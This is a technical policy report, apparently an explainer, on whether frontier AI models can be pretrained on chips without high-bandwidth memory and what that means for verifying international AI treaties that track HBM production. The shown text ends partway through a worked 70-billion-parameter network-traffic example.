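# Training AI Models on Chips Without High-Bandwidth Memory, and What It Means for Treaty Verification

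## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why would a treaty watch it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made by stacking thin memory chips and mounting the stack right beside a processor. Nearly all the processors that companies use to train large AI models have it. Three firms make almost all of it, so several proposals for an international agreement on AI would have inspectors watch its production. But some processors do the same arithmetic with cheaper memory, or with memory built into the processor. If a developer could train a frontier model (one near the limit of current capability) on these processors, inspectors who watched only HBM would miss the training.

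A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. An accelerator is a chip specialised for that work. The cores of an ordinary computer's central processing unit (CPU) can handle complicated instructions, but an accelerator gives up that versatility to do as many multiplications and additions per second as possible (Patel, Xie and Bennett, *Scaling the Memory Wall*, 2025). Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common accelerators. Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and measure speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, which does 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers.

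Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Inference is running the finished model. During inference the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each one. Most inference is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can reach the processor, rather than by the speed of arithmetic, as Patel and colleagues explain. In pretraining the chip processes many tokens together, so it can use a weight many times each time it reads it from memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Best DRAMs For Artificial Intelligence* nonetheless ranks training as the heavier user of bandwidth, probably because it measures total traffic, while Patel and colleagues measure traffic per operation.

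### The kinds of memory

SRAM is memory on the same die (piece of silicon circuitry) as the processor. It is extremely fast but takes up so much silicon per byte that designers use it sparingly. Everything else in the table below is DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. DDR serves CPUs, LPDDR is a low-power version for phones and laptops, and GDDR is for graphics cards. Frank Ferro of the chip-design firm Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that all these types of DRAM, including HBM, use basically the same memory technology and differ in how the processor accesses it.

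| Memory (one unit) | Typical bandwidth | Typical capacity | Relative cost per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM (on one large processor die) | tens of TB/s | tens to hundreds of MB | highest by a wide margin |
| DDR5 (one module) | about 50 GB/s | 16–128 GB | lowest; the baseline |
| LPDDR5X (one package) | about 35–70 GB/s | 8–32 GB | above DDR |
| GDDR7 (one chip) | about 110–130 GB/s | 2–3 GB | above DDR, below HBM |
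| HBM3E (one stack) | about 1,000–1,200 GB/s | 24–36 GB | four to five times DDR5 until 2025, with the gap narrowing since |

The bandwidth figures are round numbers for current parts. For DRAM, bandwidth is the number of data wires times the speed of each wire, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. A DDR5 module has 64 data wires at about 6.4 gigabits per second each, which gives 51 GB/s. A GDDR7 chip has only 32, but each runs at 28 gigabits per second or more, which gives at least 112 GB/s. An HBM3E stack runs each wire at only 8 to 9.6 gigabits per second, but it has 1,024 of them, so it reaches a terabyte per second or slightly more.

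A processor normally uses several memory units at once, so the gap between finished products is smaller than the gap between rows of the table. Sixteen GDDR7 chips around one processor would give it about 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth, but only 32 to 48 GB to hold the model. Nvidia's GB200 has 192 GB at 8 TB/s for each GPU, according to Patel and colleagues. This difference in bandwidth is consistent with the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which describes HBM's bandwidth as "often several times greater" than that of DDR and GDDR.

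The cost column is the least certain part of the table. Semiconductor Engineering ranks GDDR as more expensive than DDR but cheaper than LPDDR and HBM, though other buyers value LPDDR for its low price, which comes from phone makers' enormous orders. HBM has no public market price because accelerator makers buy it on confidential contracts, so Stanford DAM's *Memory Prices*, a university price tracker, relies on analysts' estimates. Prices have also changed considerably. In December 2025, the market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported that HBM3E had cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, and it expected the gap to shrink to "one to two times" by the end of 2026 because ordinary DRAM had become so expensive. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of HBM (the silicon disc on which a plant makes many dies at once) brought in less revenue than a wafer of server DDR5, according to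 TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026). Suppliers fix HBM prices once a year, and ordinary DRAM prices had risen faster than the contracts allowed for. A builder who avoids HBM to save money on memory therefore saves less than the older price ratios suggest.

### How manufacturers build it, and why it is scarce

Chip designers have known since the 1990s that processor speeds were growing much faster than the speed of the memory that feeds them. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). AMD began working on a solution in the mid-2000s, and its partner SK hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013. The first product to use it was an AMD gaming graphics card in 2015. Nvidia put HBM into a data-centre GPU a year later, and it has since become nearly mandatory for high-end accelerators.

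High-bandwidth memory starts as DRAM dies much like any others. The plant etches thousands of tiny vertical holes through each die and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and signals between layers. The plant then thins the dies, adds small metal bumps to both faces and bonds eight or twelve of them on top of a base die, which handles communication with the processor. The finished stack needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board, so a packaging firm mounts the two side by side on an interposer, a slab (often of silicon) with very fine wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes most advanced processors, dominates this kind of packaging under the name CoWoS.

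Each of these steps has a drawback. The vias take up area, so an HBM die holds fewer bits than a DDR die of the same size. Patel and colleagues compare an SK hynix DDR4 die at 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre with an HBM3 die at 0.16. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reported a higher penalty from Micron, which warned at a conference in August 2026 that HBM uses three times as much silicon as DDR5 and that the gap widens with each generation. Stacking multiplies the losses, since one bad bond can spoil all the dies in a stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, a stack with eight bonds is intact only 92% of the time, and taller stacks do worse. The number of stacks is also limited because they must touch the edge of the processor, and only two of its four edges are free for them.

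High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, by AI Frontiers' estimate, and limits how many such chips the world can make. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that if the supply of HBM3E were completely fixed, every 100,000 of Nvidia's older H200 accelerators produced for China could delay about 75,000 of its newer B200s, because both use the same HBM3E stacks. Supply is not completely fixed, so this is an upper bound, but it shows why governments came to treat HBM as a means of controlling AI chip production. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024.

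### Three makers

SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States controlled 97% of HBM wafer production in early 2026, according to AI Frontiers. Their ranking changes from quarter to quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). China's leading DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was then making second-generation HBM and developing the third, which would still leave it three to four years behind the leaders.

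The DRAM market as a whole is also concentrated. The same three firms held 88% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and CXMT held 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). HBM differs more from other DRAM in who buys it. Ordinary DRAM goes into every phone, car and office computer, so an inspector learns nothing about AI from a shipment of it. Almost all HBM goes to accelerator makers. An inspector who can count the stacks leaving a handful of plants, and follow them to a handful of packaging lines, can make a fair estimate of how many new accelerators exist.

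### What the proposals would have inspectors watch

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took a little more compute than the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify these limits because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them.

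Under Article VI of their draft, inspectors would track each new chip through the fabrication of HBM and logic dies (the processors themselves), testing, packaging and assembly, until it reached a declared facility. Any production they could not track would stop. In the notes to the article, the drafters suggest starting with HBM plants, logic plants and the steps after them, along with key inputs such as extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest chip patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. The version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same notes.

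In those notes, HBM also serves to identify AI chips. The plants that make AI chips also make phone chips, and inspectors need a way to tell the two apart. Scher and colleagues propose to recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised matrix-multiplication circuits, "among other factors", though they acknowledge that designs will change. They also point out that officials find it harder to judge a chip's function from the outside than a missile's. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to hold one. The row of memory stacks beside the processor is about the closest thing an AI chip has to a missile's recognisable shape.

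Other authors rely on the same narrow supply chain but put less emphasis on memory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) has countries report the location, specifications and unique identifiers of "cutting-edge, AI-specialized chips", so whether a chip must be reported depends on its type. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a chain of custody, in which firms document every transfer of components along the chip supply chain. It also includes inspections of fabs (chip plants) for unauthorised production.

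In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals. Six include some form of production tracking, and only the MIRI agreement would restrict exports of non-AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten base their own case for tracking new chips on four bottlenecks: TSMC's advanced packaging, the three HBM makers, ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's near-monopoly of advanced logic. They argue that because so few plants are involved, an authority that lost track of new chips could, in the worst case, halt production. Their argument covers only AI accelerators, and they leave to further research whether consumer GPUs and CPUs could also be used to break an agreement.

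### Does the MIRI draft define chips by memory or by computing power?

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues uses thresholds for both computing capacity and memory, and exceeding either is enough. Article II defines AI chips as integrated circuits designed primarily for AI, possibly along with other hardware that a user "can effectively repurpose", and leaves a precise list to an annex. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest. They rely more on the term "covered chip cluster", which means any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than sixteen H100s (15,824 TFLOP/s or 1,280 GB). Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Article V requires every covered cluster to be in a declared and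 monitored facility.

The memory half of this test doesn't specify a type of memory. Forty-one graphics cards in one building, each with 32 GB of GDDR and no HBM, have 1,312 GB in total, so they would count however slow their processors were. A machine with no HBM and only 100 GB of on-chip SRAM would still count if it could do 20,000 TFLOP/s. The draft is less clear about whether "accelerator memory" includes memory that belongs to a neighbouring CPU but that the accelerator can use. The drafters explain in their commentary that HBM and other chip metrics matter in training, but less than operations per second. They added the memory limit to stop developers from spreading an illegal run across many small clusters.

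The MIRI draft uses a computing-power test for clusters, so chips without HBM still count. A hidden cluster of them above either limit would be illegal under Article V. But the draft relies partly on HBM to find and track the chips that go into clusters, and that method would miss HBM-free chips. Whether anyone noticed these chips leaving the factory would depend on how closely inspectors watched the logic plants, and on whether they could recognise an AI processor by its circuits alone.

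Koopmanschap and Barten's four bottlenecks have the same weakness. A processor that uses GDDR or LPDDR needs no HBM, and because it has far fewer memory wires, it generally needs no interposer either. That leaves two bottlenecks, the logic plants and the lithography machines. Both are still very narrow, and they may well be enough for monitoring advanced processors. But the logic plants also make phone and gaming chips in large numbers, and inspectors there could not use HBM, the most convenient sign, to tell AI processors from these other chips.

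MIRI's drafters anticipated part of this. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* would restrict research into training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware", as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. That might slow the development of new techniques for training without HBM, but it would not affect methods that researchers have already published.

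## How much memory bandwidth and capacity does pretraining need?

Pretraining needs less memory bandwidth than the HBM in large training clusters provides. Most of the work is matrix multiplication (multiplying tables of numbers), in which a chip can use each number it fetches from memory hundreds or thousands of times. A gaming card with GDDR memory therefore has enough bandwidth to keep its processor busy with this work. Memory capacity is harder to do without. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 16 terabytes during training, and a developer whose chips have little memory has to spread that over hundreds of them, or in the worst case tens of thousands.

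### The roofline model

A chip training a model has to do arithmetic and move data between memory and processor, and either can limit its speed. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the usual way to work out which one does. The time for arithmetic is the number of FLOP divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s, and the time for memory traffic is the number of bytes moved divided by the memory bandwidth. Chips can do both at once, so at best the whole job takes as long as the slower of the two. With no overlap, it takes the sum of both, which is at most twice as long.

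Dividing a job's FLOP by the bytes it moves gives its arithmetic intensity, in FLOP per byte. Dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its memory bandwidth gives the chip's ridge point, in the same unit. The highest speed the chip can reach on that job is then

speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × bandwidth).

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line climbs to the ridge point and then stays flat, hence the name "roofline". An H100 does 989 TFLOP/s and reads 3.35 TB/s, so its ridge point is about 295 FLOP per byte. A job with an intensity of 30 could run at about 100 TFLOP/s at most, a tenth of the peak, while a job with an intensity of 3,000 could run at full speed and wouldn't benefit from extra bandwidth.

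### Matrix multiplication and decode

Suppose a chip multiplies two n-by-n matrices of 16-bit numbers. The result has n² entries, and each takes about n multiplications and n additions, so the total is about 2n³ FLOP. The chip reads two matrices and writes a third, moving 3n² two-byte numbers, or 6n² bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 2n³ / 6n², or n/3 FLOP per byte. For n = 8,192, Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives 2,730 FLOP per byte, about nine times the H100's ridge point. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data moved by only four, so larger matrices need less bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic.

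A layer in a language model takes B tokens, each represented by D numbers, and multiplies them by a D-by-F matrix of weights. The intensity, in FLOP per byte, is BDF / (BD + DF + BF). This is close to B when B is much smaller than D and F, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for B tokens. The Nvidia guide gives an intensity of 124 FLOP per byte for 128 tokens and an 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix.

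In pretraining, B is large. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a batch of 512 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, on 128 GPUs. Each GPU gets about 16,000 tokens, while an H100 needs only about 300 to run at full speed. The backward pass, in which the chip works out how each weight should change, consists of matrix multiplications with the same three dimensions, so it also has enough tokens to run at full speed.

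In decode, the stage of inference that generates text token by token, each sequence contributes only one token per step, so B is the number of sequences the chip processes at once. With one sequence, the intensity is about 1 and an H100 can use at most 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s with 32 sequences at a time. The chips drew 90% of their maximum power while reading the prompts, when they could process many tokens together, but only 34% during decode. Larger batches help only in part, because the chip must also read a separate stored record of earlier tokens for each sequence. Training has this problem only when it includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and then learns from it.

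### Ridge points of current chips

| Chip | Memory | Dense BF16 speed (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB HBM3 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Blackwell Ultra (in the GB300) | about 280 GB HBM3E | 2,500 | 8.0 | 313 |
| Rubin | 288 GB HBM4 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB GDDR6X | 165 | 1.01 | 164 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 210 | 1.79 | 117 |

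BF16 is the 16-bit number format most common in training. "Dense" means the speed without sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications if half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training can't use sparsity. Nvidia advertises 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100 with sparsity, so the dense speed is half of that. Nvidia's figure for a GB300 rack, 360,000 TFLOP/s for 72 GPUs, also appears to include sparsity, so the table halves it too, which gives 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU. Lockwood, a researcher who keeps reference pages on this hardware, lists a slightly lower 2,250 TFLOP/s for the closely related B300, which would put its ridge point at 281.

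Rubin is Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU. *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, in Tom's Hardware, gave its bandwidth as 22 TB/s, but Nvidia now lists 19.2 TB/s. The higher figure would lower the ridge point to 182.

The two gaming cards have the lowest ridge points in the table, even though their memory is much slower. An RTX 5090 has about 8.6 GB/s of bandwidth for each TFLOP/s of arithmetic, and an H100 has 3.4. The H100 has 1.9 times the bandwidth of the 5090 but 4.7 times the arithmetic throughput. So a matrix multiplication large enough to use an H100's full arithmetic throughput is more than large enough to do the same on a 5090.

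The 5090 and 4090 have lower ridge points than the H100 mainly because they do less arithmetic per second, which is partly a product decision. Training normally multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up thousands of the products in a 32-bit total, so that rounding errors don't build up. Nvidia's specifications show that both cards run at half speed in this mode. With 16-bit totals, the 5090's ridge point would rise to 234, and the 4090's would rise to 328, which is higher than the H100's. A low ridge point doesn't make a card fast, and a developer would need nearly five 5090s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100.

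### On-chip memory can replace bandwidth

The n/3 formula assumes that the chip reads each matrix from memory only once. This would require keeping a lot of data in on-chip SRAM, and large matrices don't fit. An 8,192-by-8,192 matrix of 16-bit numbers takes 134 MB, while the main cache of an RTX 5090 holds about 100 MB. The chip therefore computes the result in square tiles and reads some of the data several times.

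To compute a tile b numbers wide, the chip needs b rows of one input matrix and b columns of the other. That is 2bn numbers, or 4bn bytes, for 2b²n FLOP, so the intensity is b/2 FLOP per byte. Doubling the tile's width halves the memory traffic but takes four times as much on-chip memory. Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung proved in 1981 that no order of operations can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor. If the on-chip memory holds S numbers, multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the standard method requires moving at least on the order of n³/√S numbers.

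An RTX 5090 needs a tile about 234 numbers wide to reach its ridge point of 117. The running totals for that tile, at four bytes each, take about 220 kilobytes, less than 1% of the card's main cache. In practice the work is split among the card's 170 cores, and the most efficient tile in the Nvidia guide, 256 by 128, has an intensity of only about 85. But neighbouring cores use many of the same rows and columns and can share them through the cache, so their tiles together act like one much larger tile.

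This leaves a lot of room to cut bandwidth. If the 5090's processor had a tenth of its current bandwidth, about 180 GB/s, the ridge point would rise to 1,170, and the tile would have to be 2,340 numbers wide and take up 22 MB. That would still fit in the existing cache, and pretraining matrices are usually large enough to fill such a tile. So a designer who can't get HBM can use more on-chip SRAM instead, at least for matrix multiplication. That SRAM is made at the logic plant, so inspectors at memory plants wouldn't see it.

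### The parts of training that bandwidth still limits

Some operations use each number only once or twice, however large the model is. Examples are normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers, and the simple functions that a model applies to each number separately. Their intensity is around 1, far below every ridge point in the table. They account for little of the arithmetic, but the arithmetic units sit mostly idle while they run. In an example from a 2020 Nvidia presentation, the heavy layers of a network ran six times faster, but the whole network sped up by less than a factor of two because normalisation and similar layers took as long as before.

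This rough estimate assumes a large language model in which each layer represents a token with 8,192 numbers, and these small operations read or write 40 times that many 16-bit numbers per token. One layer's matrix multiplications in the forward pass take about 1.6 billion FLOP per token, or 7.7 microseconds on an RTX 5090 at peak speed. The small operations move 0.66 MB, which takes another 0.37 microseconds, or 5% more time. On an H100 they add 12%, because the multiplications finish much sooner. On the imagined 5090 with a tenth of its bandwidth, they would add 48%. Limited bandwidth would therefore begin to noticeably slow training somewhere between a fifth and a tenth of the card's current bandwidth, and it would slow the small operations well before the matrix multiplications.

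Programmers can reduce this memory traffic by fusing operations, which means doing several in one pass while the data is still on the chip. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025), a program for training models on gaming cards, fuses nearly all the operations between one matrix multiplication and the next.

Attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, benefits even more from fusion. Without fusion, the chip writes a table of scores for every pair of tokens to memory, reads it back to turn the scores into proportions, then writes and reads the result, moving eight bytes per pair in total. If the model compares tokens using 128 numbers each, as is common, the two matrix multiplications take 512 FLOP per pair, so the intensity is only about 64 FLOP per byte. A fused program such as FlashAttention processes the table in tiles and never writes it to memory, which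 raises the intensity far above the ridge point. Fused attention is now standard, so this is a problem only for chips that lack the software.

The optimiser step, which updates the weights, has an intensity below 1, but it happens only once per batch. With Adam, the usual optimiser, it moves about 28 bytes per weight, while the rest of training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. If the chips divide the update among themselves, the ratio of update time to arithmetic time is 28/6 times the ridge point, divided by the number of tokens in the batch. For a batch of two million tokens, the update takes 0.03% as long as the arithmetic on a 5090 and 0.07% as long on an H100.

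Mixture-of-experts models come closer to being limited by memory bandwidth. Most of their weights are in many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer and sends each token to eight, so each expert processes on average one token in 32. If a GPU has 16,000 tokens, each expert gets about 500. Each expert's matrices are also small, about 7,168 by 2,048, so the intensity is about 390, not far above the H100's ridge point. With half as many tokens, it falls to about 220, which is below the H100's ridge point but still above the 5090's. Developers can raise the intensity by collecting tokens for each expert from many GPUs, though this increases traffic between them.

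Very large runs cause a similar problem even in models without experts. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* points out that total training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters (weights), while the work in one layer for one batch grows only roughly in proportion to that number. Developers therefore have to split each multiplication into smaller pieces to spread it over more chips, and bandwidth can limit the speed of very thin pieces. The paper's analysis covers runs beyond 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft.

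### Lower precision

Many developers now do most of their multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Memory bandwidth stays the same, so the ridge point at least doubles. On an RTX 5090 it rises from 117 to 234, and on an H100 from 295 to 591. But 8-bit numbers also take up half as many bytes, so the intensity of the multiplication doubles too. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, a Google chip needs 240 tokens to run at full speed with 16-bit numbers and 243 with 8-bit numbers.

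On Rubin, the two effects don't cancel. Rubin is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its ridge point rises from 208 to 911 and the number of tokens it needs rises from 208 to about 456. Going from 8-bit numbers to Nvidia's 4-bit format doubles the ridge point but also halves the bytes per number, so the required number of tokens stays at about 456. Pretraining provides many more tokens than that, except perhaps in small experts.

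Lower precision increases the share of time spent on operations that were already short of bandwidth. Schultheis and Alistarh's program uses 8-bit numbers for the main multiplications but keeps attention and the simple functions between layers in 16 bits. These 16-bit operations don't get faster, so in the estimate above, the 5% they add on a 5090 would become about 10%.

### Why training takes 16 bytes per parameter

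Inference with 16-bit weights needs two bytes of memory per parameter. Training needs about eight times as much, because the program also has to store the gradient (how much and in which direction each weight should change) and the optimiser's records. For every weight, the Adam optimiser keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, known as moments.

| What the program stores | Bytes per parameter |
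|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, for the multiplications | 2 |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The master copy exists because BF16 rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2% of a parameter's value, and most updates are smaller than that. Some programs do without the master copy, which is why *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) counts 12 bytes per parameter.

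At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters has a training state of 16 TB. The number of devices needed just to hold it depends on the memory of each one:

| Device | Memory | Devices needed for 16 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 288 GB of HBM4 | 56 |
| H100 | 80 GB of HBM3 | 200 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 364 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB of GDDR7 | 500 |
| Groq, first generation | 230 MB of SRAM | about 69,600 |

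The Cerebras device is a single processor the size of a dinner plate, and the Groq chip is an ordinary-sized processor for inference. Both keep the model in SRAM. Groq's newer chip appears to have about 500 MB, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*, so holding 16 TB would still take 32,000 chips. SRAM chips look much better suited to inference than to training. Adiletta and colleagues estimate that running a 70-billion-parameter model takes four Cerebras processors or hundreds of Groq chips. Training that model at 16 bytes per parameter would take 26 Cerebras processors or nearly 4,900 of the first Groq chips.

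These counts are minimums because they leave no room for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the program must keep until the backward pass uses them. Their size depends on how many tokens the cluster is processing at once. A common rule of thumb for 16-bit training with fused attention is that each layer needs 34 bytes for every number that represents a token. A trillion-parameter model without experts might have 128 layers and represent each token with 25,600 numbers. Its activations would then take 111 MB per token, or 456 GB for one sequence of 4,096 tokens. A cluster usually works on many sequences at once, so activations could easily take up more memory than the training state unless the program uses methods to reduce them.

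### Ways to need less memory

The main way to reduce activation memory is recomputation. The program saves only the input to each layer and recalculates everything inside the layer when the backward pass reaches it. In the example above, this cuts the activations from 456 GB to 27 GB per sequence. The forward pass makes up about a third of the arithmetic in training, so repeating all of it adds about a third to the total. A developer with a little more memory can save the results of the matrix multiplications and repeat only the operations that take little arithmetic.

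Sharding means dividing the training state among the chips instead of giving each chip a full copy. A seven-billion-parameter model has a training state of 112 GB, which is too much for one H100, but eight H100s that share it need 14 GB each. The device counts in the table already assume perfect sharding. According to Schultheis and Alistarh, sharding the optimiser's records adds no communication. Sharding the weights always adds some, because each chip then has to fetch the weights it lacks.

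Storing these records at lower precision reduces the total memory needed. If the program stores Adam's two averages in 8 bits each, they take two bytes per parameter instead of eight, and the trillion-parameter model needs 10 TB instead of 16. That would fit on 125 H100s or 313 RTX 5090s, but it would still take about 43,500 first-generation Groq chips. Leaving out the master copy as well would bring the total down to 6 TB. Schultheis and Alistarh keep both the averages and the weights in 16 bits and compensate for the lower precision with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with odds that make the result right on average. They decided against 8-bit averages because they wanted to avoid approximations that slightly change the training algorithm.

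A program can also offload data, which means moving it from the accelerator to the host computer's ordinary DRAM. Schultheis and Alistarh's basic program could train a model with 0.5 billion parameters on a card with 16 GB, but ran out of memory at 1.5 billion. With recomputation, 16-bit averages and offloading, the same card could train a model with seven billion parameters. The card only had to hold two layers at a time, one in use and one in transit, while about 54 GB stayed in the host's memory.

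Yuan and colleagues went further, training models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. Their program sends each layer to the GPU just before it is needed and sends the gradients back. The roofline model applies here too, with the bandwidth of the host link in place of memory bandwidth. An RTX 5090 can receive about 64 GB/s over PCIe, which puts its ridge point for that link at about 3,300 FLOP per byte. It would therefore need to process at least 3,300 tokens each time a layer passes through so that the link doesn't limit its speed. That is demanding but possible in pretraining.

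Offloading adds capacity without more HBM, but it doesn't make an accelerator faster. At 40% of its peak speed, a single H200 would take about 80 years to do 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Which limit comes first?

A developer who wants to finish a run in a reasonable time needs many chips for their arithmetic alone, and each chip adds memory. At 40% utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs, doing 10²⁴ FLOP of 16-bit training in 100 days would take about 1,400 RTX 5090s. That amount of training is the most that the MIRI draft would allow. (Schultheis and Alistarh measured about 50% utilisation on single workstations, and a large cluster would probably do worse.) The 1,400 chips would have 44 TB of memory in total, nearly three times the training state of the trillion-parameter model.

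The small amount of memory on each graphics card becomes a limit before bandwidth or total capacity does. A 5090 has more memory relative to its computing speed than an H100 (0.15 GB per TFLOP/s against 0.08), but each card holds so little that the developer has to divide the model among at least 500 cards, instead of 200 H100s or 56 Rubins. Those cards then have to exchange data over much slower links.

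Chips that rely on SRAM run out of memory capacity long before they run out of bandwidth. For example, 1,400 first-generation Groq chips would hold only 0.3 TB, so the developer would need about 50 times as many just to store the training state, even if the run couldn't use the extra computing power. LPDDR offers plenty of capacity, but a fast processor with only a few packages of it could be limited to a few hundred GB/s or less, which is slow enough that the small operations between matrix multiplications start to slow training down.

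## If a model is split over many small-memory chips, does the network become the limit?

The network does become the limit for gaming cards. A model with 70 billion parameters needs dozens of 32 GB cards to hold its training state, and these cards exchange results over much slower links than data-centre GPUs do. In the worked example below, this traffic adds about 40% to the time for each training step. A different layout and a larger batch reduce the total overhead to about 20%, but this gets harder as the cluster grows. Developers can also train with far less communication between sites, using methods that let groups of chips work together over ordinary internet connections. However, each group usually has to hold the whole model and needs its own fast network.

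### Four ways to divide the work

Developers combine four methods to spread a training run over many chips.

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a copy of the model | gradients | once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | a slice of every weight matrix in its layers | partial results for every token | several times per layer |
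| Pipeline parallelism | a block of consecutive layers | the numbers that represent each token | once per block in each direction |
| Expert parallelism | some of the experts in each layer | tokens on their way to and from experts | twice per layer in each direction |

A small-memory chip cannot hold a full copy of a large model, so each "copy" in data parallelism is a group of chips that split one model among themselves using the other methods.

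Tensor parallelism causes the most frequent traffic. Each chip multiplies its input by its slice of the weights, and the chips must then add up their partial results before continuing. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) therefore advises keeping tensor parallelism inside one server. Epoch AI notes that developers use it only over fast connections such as NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs.

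The traffic from each method grows with the number of chips it covers, but the size of the cluster is the product of those numbers, so using several methods moderately keeps total traffic down. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, which its developers trained on 4,096 GPUs. They ran 64 copies of the model and split each eight ways by tensor and eight ways by pipeline.

Expert parallelism matters because many large models now use experts. In DeepSeek-V3, 7,168 numbers represent each token, and each layer sends the token to eight experts. If all eight are on other chips, the forward pass through one layer moves about 230 KB per token, including the results that come back. The experts do about 0.7 billion FLOP per token, or roughly 3,100 FLOP per byte moved. That is just below an RTX 5090's ridge point of 3,300 for its PCIe link (the standard slot that connects a card to its computer),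 so at the card's peak speed the transfers would take slightly longer than the arithmetic. Developers can shorten the transfers by sending 8-bit numbers or by choosing experts that share a server.

### A 70-billion-parameter example

In this example, a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers on 64 RTX 5090s, in eight servers of eight. The model represents each token with 8,192 numbers, and each training step processes 65,536 tokens. Each server holds ten consecutive layers (pipeline parallelism), and its eight cards split every matrix in those layers (tensor parallelism). At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes 1,120 GB, or 17.5 GB per card, which leaves about 14 GB on each card for everything else.

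The arithmetic takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in total. At 40% of their peak of 210 TFLOP/s each, the 64 cards do 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and finish in 5.1 seconds, not counting any time they spend waiting for data.

The cards in a server have to add up their partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each time, the results are 8,192 two-byte numbers for each of 65,536 tokens, or 1.07 GB. In the usual method for eight cards, each card sends 1.75 times that amount. Over ten layers, each card therefore sends 1.07 × 1.75 × 4 × 10, or about 75 GB per step.

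| Link | Speed in each direction | Time for 75 GB |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0, at its peak | 64 GB/s | 1.2 seconds |
| PCIe 5.0, through the server's memory | about 38 GB/s | 2.0 seconds |
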